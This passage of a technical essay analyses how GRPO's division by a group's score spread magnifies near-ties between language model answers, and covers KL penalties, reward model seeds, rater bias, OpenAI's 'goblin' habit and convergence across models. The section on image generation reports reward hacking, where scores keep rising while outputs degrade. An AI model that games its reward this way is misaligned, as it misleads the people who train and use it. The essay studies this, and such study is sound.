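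These theorists count a policy that settles on one of two equally good actions as a success, because it earns the maximum reward. They expect to prove that this collapse happens, while Sinha and colleagues want to prevent it, so the missing proof isn't evidence that ties survive. For now, conclusions about what happens to tied answers in the long run under sampling rest on the expected update and on simulations.

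### An earlier suspicion about the update equation

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attributed mode collapse to a different part of the update, the comparison of each reward with PPO's learned estimate of expected reward. In the post's example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The estimate starts at 0 and changes to the latest reward after every attempt. Each time "party" lowers the estimate, the next "wedding" earns more than the estimate and the update raises its logit again, so the logit grows without limit.

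The example concerns unequal rewards, but the same mechanism treats an exact tie differently. If both words earned a reward of 1, the reward for the first one sampled would exceed the initial estimate of 0, and that word's probability would rise from 50% to 73%. The estimate would then be 1, so every later advantage would be zero and the probabilities would stay the same, with no feedback loop to widen the gap that chance had created.

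The proposed remedy is to compare each reward with the estimate for the action taken, which limits the total boost each action receives. If pizza earns 10 and cookies earn 11, a policy that starts with no preference settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies, whereas PPO would move towards choosing only cookies. Two tied actions would end with their starting odds.

Einhorn trained a tiny transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, against its own previous move. PPO quickly settled on one strategy. The modified update kept a mixture of strategies, but its results varied between trials, and the policy seemed to drift slowly towards choosing at random, which would make the reward nearly irrelevant. A planned comparison on text adventure games failed because the language models didn't learn to play.

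One commenter objected that the estimate keeps oscillating only because its learning rate is constant, and that the oscillation does not cause mode collapse. Turner replied that it did in the toy example, and that the modified update converges even with a constant learning rate, but thought that gradually lowering the rate would probably fix the problem in PPO. Turner wrote the analysis believing that reinforcement learning from human feedback was responsible for mode collapse in language models. By the time the post appeared, other evidence had persuaded Turner that it was less responsible than the analysis had assumed.

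## How dividing by the group's spread magnifies near-ties

Updates separate two exactly tied answers only while the policy still makes mistakes. A near-tie can instead have its largest effect after the mistakes are gone, because the original version of GRPO divides the difference between each response's score and the group's mean by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In a group of two responses with scores δ apart, each score lies δ/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also δ/2. Dividing by it gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the gap is 0.25 or 0.0025. If the scores tie exactly, both equal the mean and both advantages are zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantage in a group of two is just the sign of the gap, so the policy learns which response scored higher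 but not by how much. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the other common definition of the standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. This changes the advantages to ±0.71, but they still don't depend on the size of the gap.

In larger groups, the result depends on what else the group contains. Here are four groups of eight:

| Scores in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages | Difference between the two good scores |
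|---|---|---|---|
| four at 1.01, four at 1.00 | 0.005 | +1, −1 | 2 |
| one at 1.01, seven at 1.00 | 0.0033 | +2.65, −0.38 | 3.02 |
| three at 1.01, four at 1.00, one at 0 | 0.332 | +0.40, +0.37, −2.65 | 0.03 |
| eight at 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |

The first and third groups contain the same two good scores, 0.01 apart. Replacing one good response with a poor one makes the spread 66 times as wide, which shrinks the difference between the good responses' advantages from 2 to 0.03. The update from the third group mostly trains the policy to avoid the poor response, while the update from the first group is based entirely on the near-tie.

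The same thing happens to the four metaphors for time. Their advantages ran from +0.03 for the river to −0.03 for the candle, and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.022 stretches them to +1.34 and −1.34.

### A near-tie counts as much as a mistake

When an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong, there is an exact formula for the size of the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G answers are correct, GRPO's update for that prompt is

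√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction for the correct answers − average direction for the incorrect ones).

An answer's direction here is the change in the policy's parameters that would make that answer more likely. The formula is written for rewards of 1 and 0, but it holds for any two different scores, because normalizing removes any constant added to the scores and any common multiplier. If four responses score 1.01 and four score 1.00, training pushes the policy towards the first four as hard as if the other four had been wrong and scored 0.

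Suppose a policy chooses Miso and Pepper equally often, never gives a poor name, and learns from groups of eight. Miso scores 0.01 higher than Pepper. Dividing by the group's spread makes the average update in Miso's favour about 210 times as large.

The division multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it doesn't change which responses that group's update favours. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes this multiplier as a factor of 1/σ in the gradient, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If training used only one prompt and had no KL penalty, the division would only change the learning rate. With many prompts, it gives a near-tied group as much influence on the shared parameters as a group with real differences in quality. With a KL penalty, it also makes the near-tied group's reward gradient much larger relative to that penalty.

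How often a near-tie is magnified depends on the policy's error rate. If the policy gives a poor answer 40% of the time, only 1.7% of groups of eight contain no poor answer. At an error rate of 10% the figure is 43%, and at 1% it is 92%. Near-ties therefore have little influence early in training and a lot later on, as the error rate falls.

That influence fades only when the policy gives the same answer almost every time. Once it chooses Miso 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain only Miso, so their advantages are all zero. In most of the remaining groups, one Pepper appears among seven Misos and gets an advantage of −2.65, the same penalty that a wrong answer would get among seven right ones.

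### Where training settles

A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and at some point this pull balances the push towards the higher-scoring answer. For two near-tied answers and groups of two, that point doesn't depend on the gap between their scores.

Suppose the policy gives answer a with probability p and answer b otherwise, and a always scores slightly higher. A copy of a shares its group with a b with probability 1 − p, which earns it +1. Otherwise it meets another a and earns 0. Its average advantage is therefore 1 − p. By the same reasoning, the average advantage of b is −p. The difference between them is

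(1 − p) − (−p) = 1,

whatever the values of p and δ. The KL penalty pulls back with a strength of β times the distance that the log-odds of a over b have moved from the reference model's. The two forces are equal when

log-odds under the policy − log-odds under the reference model = 1/β.

The optimum without the division moves the log-odds by δ/β instead. (Leaving out the division in practice gives half of that in groups of two, because each response's own score is part of the mean that the algorithm subtracts. Bay and Yearick note that this factor, (G − 1)/G in general, works like a change in learning rate; with a KL penalty, a matching change in β would offset it.)

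GRPO's standard way of estimating the penalty leads to a different balance. Vojnovic and Yun show that at a policy which further updates leave unchanged, the estimate acts like a KL divergence averaged over the reference model's responses. This is forward KL in the terms used above, although they call it reverse KL. The balance for groups of two becomes

1/β = (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p,

where q is the probability of a under the reference model. The gap is missing from this equation too, but the resulting preference is much milder. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and their scores differ by 0.01, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer are as follows:

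| β | Optimum without the division | With the division, exact KL penalty | With the division, GRPO's usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 to 1 | 490 million to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 × 10^43 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

A gap of 0.0001 would bring the odds in the first column close to even and leave the other two columns unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as the default β in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. At that value, the odds in the last column would be 50 to 1, so a user who asked ten times would probably see only one of the answers.

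The division can also weaken a preference. Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic 6.9 above Hsieh Su-wei, another correct answer to the Wimbledon question. At β = 0.05, the optimum without the division moves the log-odds by 138, while the balance with the division moves them by 20. In groups of two, the division has the same effect as setting every gap to 1, so it magnifies gaps below 1 and shrinks those above 1. Whether the division makes a policy more or less concentrated depends partly on the scale of its reward model.

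### What weakens the effect

The calculation assumes that each answer always gets the same score. That is true of a one-word answer such as "oak", but not of a river metaphor, which can be phrased in ways that score differently. A river metaphor will therefore sometimes lose to a candle metaphor even if river metaphors score higher on average. Vojnovic and Yun allow for varying scores. In groups of two, the shift in log-odds becomes the confidence margin divided by β, where the confidence margin is the probability that a outscores b minus the probability that b outscores a.

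This brings back the dependence on the gap. Suppose rivers lead candles by 0.01 on average, and the scores within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The margin is then only 0.056. At β = 0.05 and with the exact KL penalty, the odds are 3.1 to 1 instead of 490 million to 1. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, the odds are 1.3 to 1, hardly more than without the division. The magnification should therefore be strongest for short answers and weakest for long, varied ones. This protection may not last, because a policy that learns which phrasings score best will use fewer phrasings, so the scores within each class will vary less and the margin will grow.

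Another limit comes from the small constant, c, that programmers usually add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Two responses whose rewards differ by δ then get advantages of ±(δ/2)/(δ/2 + c). If c is 0.0001, a gap of 0.01 still gives ±0.98, but a gap of 0.0002 gives ±0.5 and one of 0.00002 gives ±0.09. The constant therefore shrinks the advantages substantially only when the gap is very small, because c is meant only to prevent division by zero.

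*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the spread reaches zero. The researchers trained agents to operate phone apps, with rewards that were often exactly equal within a group. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so only the KL penalty acts on the policy, pulling it back toward the reference model. During training, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. Their problem was too little signal, whereas a reward model with continuous scores almost always supplies some difference for the division to magnify. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Expand and Prune* that clustered rewards leave many images with almost no advantage, but this applies to the images nearest the mean, since the squared advantages in a group still average about 1.

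Clipping removes the benefit of moving a probability past a set limit in one update. This slows the change in the policy without altering where it ends. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when an unclipped update would. In their simulations with exact averages, clipping affected between 54% and 100% of samples early in training, yet every run reached the same end point as without it. Reusing each batch of sampled responses for several updates made the policies slightly more concentrated.

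When two answers have fixed scores, larger groups strengthen the preference between them. Once b is rare, a group that contains it usually contains only one copy, whose advantage is −√(G − 1), while the average advantage of a is close to zero. With the exact KL penalty and a small β, the log-odds therefore move by about √(G − 1)/β, which is 1/β for groups of two and 2.65/β for groups of eight. With GRPO's usual penalty and β at 0.05, increasing the group size from two to eight raises the odds from 40:1 to about 100:1.

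Larger groups do have a better chance of including a poor answer, which widens the spread. If the policy gives a poor answer 1% of the time, 47% of groups of 64 include at least one. When one answer scores 0 and the rest score near 1, a gap of 0.01 between two good answers becomes a difference in advantage of only 0.08. But the other 53% of groups still magnify the near-tie in full, so the average push falls by only about half.

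*Save Your Saturated Data* examines a deliberate version of this, in which the trainer adds artificial zero-reward responses to a group of correct ones. This is meant to make exact ties useful for training. One added zero gives each of eight correct responses an advantage of 1/3 instead of 0. By the same arithmetic, adding a zero to a group split between 1.00 and 1.01 would give all the good responses a similar positive advantage, cutting the difference in advantage between the two scores from 1.87 to 0.03.

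### "Illusory advantage" in image generation

The best-known experiments on this effect use image-generating models. Wang and colleagues noticed that reward models give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the tiny spread in these scores produces large advantages. The researchers call this "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while the images get worse.

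They trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. Some runs used scores from HPSv2 or UnifiedReward, two reward models for images. With HPSv2, image quality collapsed around step 160, and the images became heavily oversaturated while their scores kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were also more tightly clustered, which fits the explanation, but the two reward models differ in many other ways, including which flaws a policy can exploit.

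Their alternative replaces scores with win rates. A separate model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. To separate the effect of the new judge from that of win rates in general, the researchers also ran a control that kept UnifiedReward's scores and converted them into win rates. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, and GenEval both test how faithfully images follow the prompt:

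| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting the scores raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14, so most of the measured improvement came from changing the judge. But the conversion noticeably reduced the drift towards dark images, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that relative comparison itself stabilizes training.

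Using win rates still magnifies near-ties, because the method divides by the standard deviation. If a judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. After the division, the advantages always run from −1.53 to +1.53, even if nobody could tell the images apart. Eight raw scores spaced 0.001 apart would give exactly the same advantages. When the gaps between scores are uneven, converting them to win rates limits how far one unusual score can stand out. It also hides the difference between a group of near-ties and a group that contains a real failure. If one image is terrible and seven are excellent, the seven still get win rates from 1/7 to 1.

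None of these runs removed the division while keeping the scores, so we can't tell from them how much of the reward hacking the division caused. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantages would only slow the drift, since the policy would still be trained on unreliable differences in score. That is right for a single prompt, where the division changes only the size of the step.

### Removing the division from a language model's training

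Li and colleagues ran that comparison with text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chat prompts, using eight responses per prompt and scores from Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on preference pairs. After ordinary GRPO, the average number of distinct answers the model gave in ten attempts at a NoveltyBench prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the average fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

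They then repeated the 8B run without the division. They also tested it with two rewards that multiply a response's quality score by a measure of its novelty. One measure was the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other response in the group. The other was the share of the other responses that differed from it in meaning, according to their classifier. The average numbers of distinct answers were:

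| Training reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| quality × new four-word sequences | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| quality × difference in meaning | 3.35 | 5.49 |

When quality was the only reward, leaving out the division recovered 0.20 of the 3.20 distinct answers lost in training, or about 6%. Even that gain may be due to chance, since GX-Chen and colleagues reported standard errors of about 0.25 for the same kind of measurement. The division was therefore not the main cause of the lost variety in this run. The training objective is a more likely cause, because at the β of 0.001 that Li and colleagues used, its optimum very strongly favours one answer even when the undivided rewards differ by only a few hundredths.

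Removing the division added 2.14 distinct answers when the reward included a novelty term, but only 0.20 when it did not. This may be because the division magnifies small quality differences in groups that are already diverse. Suppose a group contains eight equally good answers that all differ in meaning. Each gets the maximum novelty score, so their rewards differ only through small differences in the quality score. Without the division, the advantages are small and the update leaves the mix of answers nearly unchanged. With it, the top-scoring answers get a large push and the others a large penalty, which moves the policy back towards repetition until the novelty term counteracts it. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

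They explain the problem in terms of noise, writing each score as true quality plus an error, and point out that the division gives every group the same total spread. That spread is mostly quality when a group's responses differ widely in quality, but entirely error when they are equally good. The division scales quality and error equally within a group, so the damage comes from giving unreliable groups as much weight as reliable ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a matching result for the estimated gradient. For a given amount of noise in the scores, the gradient's smallest possible average squared error is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the spread of a group's scores quadruples that minimum.

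Leaving out the division also improved quality. With the quality-only reward, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing prompts of another benchmark, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. If the division had been magnifying real differences between responses, removing it should have made the responses worse.

Gao and colleagues show that variety can collapse even without dividing by the group's spread. They trained Qwen3.5-9B this way, with a reward that combined quality and difference from the rest of the group. With two responses per prompt, distinct answers on NoveltyBench fell from 4.33 to 2.65, and with eight they fell to 3.51. The researchers trace this to subtracting the group's mean. In a group of two, both responses earn the same bonus for differing from each other, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Larger groups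 keep part of the bonus, but always less than half.

They also measured what the division adds. In one test, the model chose among four options of unequal quality and earned a bonus for variety. The final probability of the best option was:

| Group size | Without the division (theory) | With the division (theory) | With the division (trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not tested |
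| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | not tested |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

Here the division made the policy less concentrated or made no difference. In another test, where the model had to reproduce the spread of opinion in international surveys, the division had a modest effect in the other direction. It raised the error from 0.491 to 0.508 with two responses per question, and from 0.181 to 0.207 with four. Neither test involved near-ties in a reward model's scores, since the four options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the survey rewards came from known answer distributions. The results do show that dividing by the spread does not always reduce variety.

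### Why many developers keep it

The spread of a reward model's scores varies from prompt to prompt. Without the division, the prompts with the widest spread would dominate training, whether or not they were the most useful for learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) attributes lower gradient variance and steadier training to the division, because it reduces the influence of those prompts. This is compatible with the result in *RAGEN-2*, which is about the error on one prompt with a narrow spread. The division shifts influence from prompts with a wide spread to prompts whose score differences may be mostly noise.

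Dividing by the spread also helps with problems that the policy rarely solves. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. Bay and Yearick simulated 150 steps of training on 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates taken from a large set of mathematics problems. Among the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. The simulated policy had one adjustable number per prompt, so unlike in a language model, progress on one prompt could not interfere with progress on another.

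Dividing by the group's spread changes what training optimizes. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division reweights each prompt by a factor that depends on the current policy and on which responses it happened to sample. As a result, the average update generally no longer follows the gradient of the original objective. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division also cancels any attempt to change a prompt's weight by rescaling its rewards.

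Dividing by the spread often does little harm when a checker can mark the answers. Li and colleagues found that it neither helped nor hurt on mathematics problems, where two correct answers get the same reward, so there is no near-tie to magnify. They recommend the division where rewards are reliable and warn against it where scores are noisy and close together.

Several versions of GRPO now leave out this division. The best known is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which only subtracts the mean. Its developers removed the division because it gave too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, a concern unrelated to ties. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also switch it off in GSPO, a related algorithm, when they train models to follow instructions, write and help with decisions. DAPO, another popular variant,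 keeps the division but discards groups whose rewards are all equal. This filter doesn't remove near-ties. Eight good responses with scores between 1.000 and 1.007 have a spread above zero, so they pass the filter and produce a full-sized update.

A developer who drops the division has to handle the scale of the scores another way, because a learning rate and β that suit Skywork V1's widely spaced scores may be badly wrong for ArmoRM's closely spaced ones.

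## Whether the winning response is arbitrary

Dividing by the group's spread can make a gap of 0.01 count as much as a mistake, but it doesn't affect which answer is ahead. If "oak" beats "maple" and nobody can say why, the result looks arbitrary. That word has at least three meanings here:

- Unrelated to quality: the winner is no better than the answers it beat.
- Unpredictable: nobody could have named the winner before training.
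- Unrepeatable: the same training with a different random seed would produce a different winner. (The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data.)

In a true tie, the winner is by definition unrelated to quality, so the only open questions are whether it is predictable and whether it is repeatable. If a reward model gives longer answers a small bonus, the longer of two equally good answers will tend to win, which makes the result both predictable and repeatable. If the winner depends on the reward model's seed, it can change when the model is retrained with a different seed, but a developer can still partly predict it by scoring the answers with the finished reward model before reinforcement learning begins.

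### What each explanation predicts

The winning response's lead could come from the random seed used to train one reward model. It could also come from a bias that many reward models share, perhaps because they were trained on judgments from similar raters. Or it could come from the reference model, because the response to which that model assigns the highest probability keeps or extends its lead when the reward scores are equal.

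These explanations predict different results when a developer changes one part of the process. Here, "base model" means the pretrained language model from which a developer trains a reward model or policy.

| What decides the winner | New seed for the reward model | New base model for the reward model | New base model for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quirk of one reward model | winner often changes | winner often changes | same winner |
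| a bias that reward models share | same winner | same winner | same winner |
| the reference model's probabilities | same winner | same winner | winner changes if the new model has a different favourite |

Developers who switch base models often switch both at once, so the last two columns are hard to separate. Chance can also break an exact tie when the groups of samples are small, so a winner that changes between runs doesn't prove that the reward model had a quirk.

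### Reward models that differ only in their seed

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. At the largest size, three billion parameters, the 25 reward models for a dialogue task were almost equally accurate. They agreed with human preferences 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

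The researchers then compared which response each reward model scored highest in the same set of samples. For the dialogue task, two reward models chose the same response this often:

| Responses to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% | 81.2% | 50% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 53.6% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

When picking the best of 32 responses, two reward models of nearly equal accuracy chose different winners more than half the time, and about two thirds of the time if their pretraining seeds differed. But they agreed far more often than they would by chance, and they tended to give each other's winners high scores. A reward model scored its own winner 1.71 above the average response. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored that winner 1.38 above average, or 81% as much.

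Near-ties would produce this pattern, because the reward models could broadly agree on which responses are good while each model's quirks decided which of them ranked first. But the samples also differed in true quality, so some of the agreement reflects those differences, and the models might agree less on exact ties.

On a summarization task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during reinforcement learning and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings became less correlated as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. The researchers conclude that the policy becomes tuned to the particular reward model that trains it. Part of the drop in correlation may arise simply because summaries from a more concentrated policy are probably more alike and therefore harder to rank.

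Some habits appeared with more than one seed. For three of the five reward models tested, about half of the policy's answers contained lists after training on the dialogue task. The same happened when the researchers averaged the scores of all five. Lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Training on the averaged score also doubled the length of summaries. Averaging should cancel a quirk that only one reward model has, so several models probably share the habits that remain. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives a similar account of later work, in which combining reward models makes them more robust but leaves some exploitable blind spots.

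### Reward models built on different base models

Changing the reward model's base model can shift which response wins in a consistent direction. The same developer used the same preference data to train the Gemma-based reward model that scored "love" highest as the greatest thing ever and the Llama-based one that scored "freedom" highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) checked whether this was a coincidence by testing ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. In versions about something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed in versions about the worst thing ever.

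The base models' probabilities for these words already showed the same difference before any preference training. To see whether training removes it, the researchers built reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during about the first third of training and then persisted. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even that many didn't close the gap between either model and a third one built on Qwen.

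Christian and colleagues contrast this family effect with the idiosyncratic preferences that come from a random seed. They kept the seeds fixed in their own training runs, so they couldn't measure the size of the seed effect. But a pattern that holds across ten reward models is unlikely to be due to chance differences between seeds.

The result also makes it harder to separate the reward model's influence from the reference model's. If a developer builds both from Gemma, the scores and the starting probabilities may both favour "love". Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favoured responses from their own base model, and that this lean remained when they separated the reward models by training data.

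### Raters who prefer familiar text

Raters can be another source of shared bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, so preference data favours typical responses even when they are no better. They measure typicality by the log probability that a base model gives a response, and write the reward as

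r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the response's true quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

If two answers tie on true quality, the last factor is the same for both, and the optimal policy raises the reference model's odds to the power 1 + α/β. The odds stay the same without the bias, but any positive α shifts them towards the answer the reference model gives more often, and a smaller β shifts them further. That answer then wins whatever the reward model's seed.

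To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then used logistic regression to measure how well the difference in log probability per token predicted which response people had rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5. When the difference in log probability per token went from one standard deviation below zero to one above, a response's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

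Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized response may also be more probable than a clumsy one, in which case α includes some real quality. Familiarity can also be useful in itself, for example to a reader who needs to understand a metaphor quickly. Whether the familiar response wins for reasons unrelated to quality therefore depends partly on whether familiarity counts as quality.

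The regression and the formula also measure typicality differently. The regression uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for responses of L tokens becomes 1 + α/(βL). With α at 0.57, two equally good answers that start at odds of 2 to 1 would end up as follows:

| Length of each answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
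|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 104 to 1 | 2.9 × 10^17 to 1 |
| 10 tokens | 3.0 to 1 | 104 to 1 |
| 200 tokens | 2.04 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

The bias could therefore help explain why so many models answer "oak", but it would barely change the odds between two particular stories. The one-token figures are an extrapolation, because α was estimated from ratings of ordinary chat responses.

A quirk specific to one reward model could still reverse the order. For one-token answers, the optimal policy favours the rarer answer if the quirk adds more than (α + β) × log(odds) to that answer's score, where the odds are the reference model's odds of the more common answer against the rarer one. At β = 0.1, the quirk must add more than 0.46 if the odds are 2 to 1, and more than 1.8 if they are 15 to 1. Quirks should therefore matter most when the reference model gives the two answers about equally often, and they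 should rarely displace a strong favourite.

Retraining the reward model would not remove a bias that comes from the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve such a bias, and that collecting more of the same preference data doesn't help.

### Predicting the winner from the starting model

If the starting model decides ties, the same answer should win in every run. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) tested this on three small pretrained models built for the purpose, repeating reinforcement learning on each with eight seeds, using both GRPO and the exact gradient. In 17 of 18 combinations of pretrained model, token class and training method, all eight runs settled on the same token. It was also the token that the paper's theory identified as the fastest-growing, so someone who knew enough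 about the model could have predicted the winner.

Runs don't always agree this well. In GX-Chen and colleagues' random-number test, some runs settled on the number that the original model favoured less. Chance probably matters more when the starting odds are close.

The format a model uses most often at the start may not be the one that wins. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematics solutions in several formats, then rewarded correct answers in any format. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of another dataset, TinyGSM, but switched mostly to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the training questions. Another model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, began with similar proportions but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's format almost exclusively,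 even though its TinyGSM-format solutions were more accurate at the start.

The formats differed in accuracy, so they were not tied, and the most accurate one won in most runs. But neither the starting proportions nor the starting accuracy predicted every winner. Model size also mattered. Of two models pretrained on the same mixture, the 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM's code, while the 1-billion-parameter model moved towards solutions in plain language.

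Comparing single runs can also make chance look like a real effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each. Results varied more between seeds than between objectives. With one objective, the measured effect was positive for two seeds and negative for the third.

Different pretraining runs can also produce different favourites. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike across seeds late in pretraining, while those of smaller models never do. The models agreed less reliably on rare words and content words than on common words and function words such as "the". Choosing between a river and a candle as an image means choosing between content words, so even large models may favour different images.

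### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a preference in one reward signal spread through several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later traced much of the word's use to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

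OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI applied this reward in training only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of the creatures rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

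The 76.2% measures how consistently the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI doesn't report how strongly it favoured them, so the case may not have begun with a near-tie. The case does show that an unpredicted habit isn't necessarily random, since the same preference appeared in most of the datasets.

The habit also persisted without the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many creature words in its supervised fine-tuning data. A preference that began in one reward signal was now in the data that later models learned to imitate. By then, a new reward model with a different seed would not have been enough to remove it. OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered the training data.

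### Agreement between different developers' models

Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers gave similar answers to the same prompt. If private quirks decided most ties, the answers should often differ. The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 is the highest. Responses to the same prompt from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts. Some responses also shared exact wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

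Schaeffer and colleagues object that unrelated prompts make the comparison too easy. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format, which makes them similar even if they contain different ideas. The researchers took answers from 43 of the original models and compared those that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for convergence in the original study.

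Two models' responses can therefore have an average similarity of 0.71 and still express different ideas. The original response pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, but that figure comes from pairs written by the same model. It is evidence that each model tends to produce similar responses, but it doesn't show that models from different developers produce the same ones.

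Counting ideas directly gives better evidence that models agree. Fifteen models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the newer metaphors for time, and 80.5% of those metaphors used a river. Among 2,150 responses from the 43 original models, the share was 90.2%. Each model gave 50 responses, so at least 10 of the 15 newer models and at least 35 of the 43 original ones used a river more than half the time.

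If there were five equally good images and each model picked its favourite independently at random, the chance that ten or more of 15 models would share a favourite would be about one in 1,800. But models from one developer often share data and methods. If each developer counts as a single draw, all three would agree one time in 25, so their agreement is much weaker evidence against chance. The topic of time is also a favourable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

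The similarity study also had no human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so models could agree on it because they have accurately learned what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's one-word census partly fills this gap because it compared models with people. It also needed no similarity threshold, since it counted identical words.

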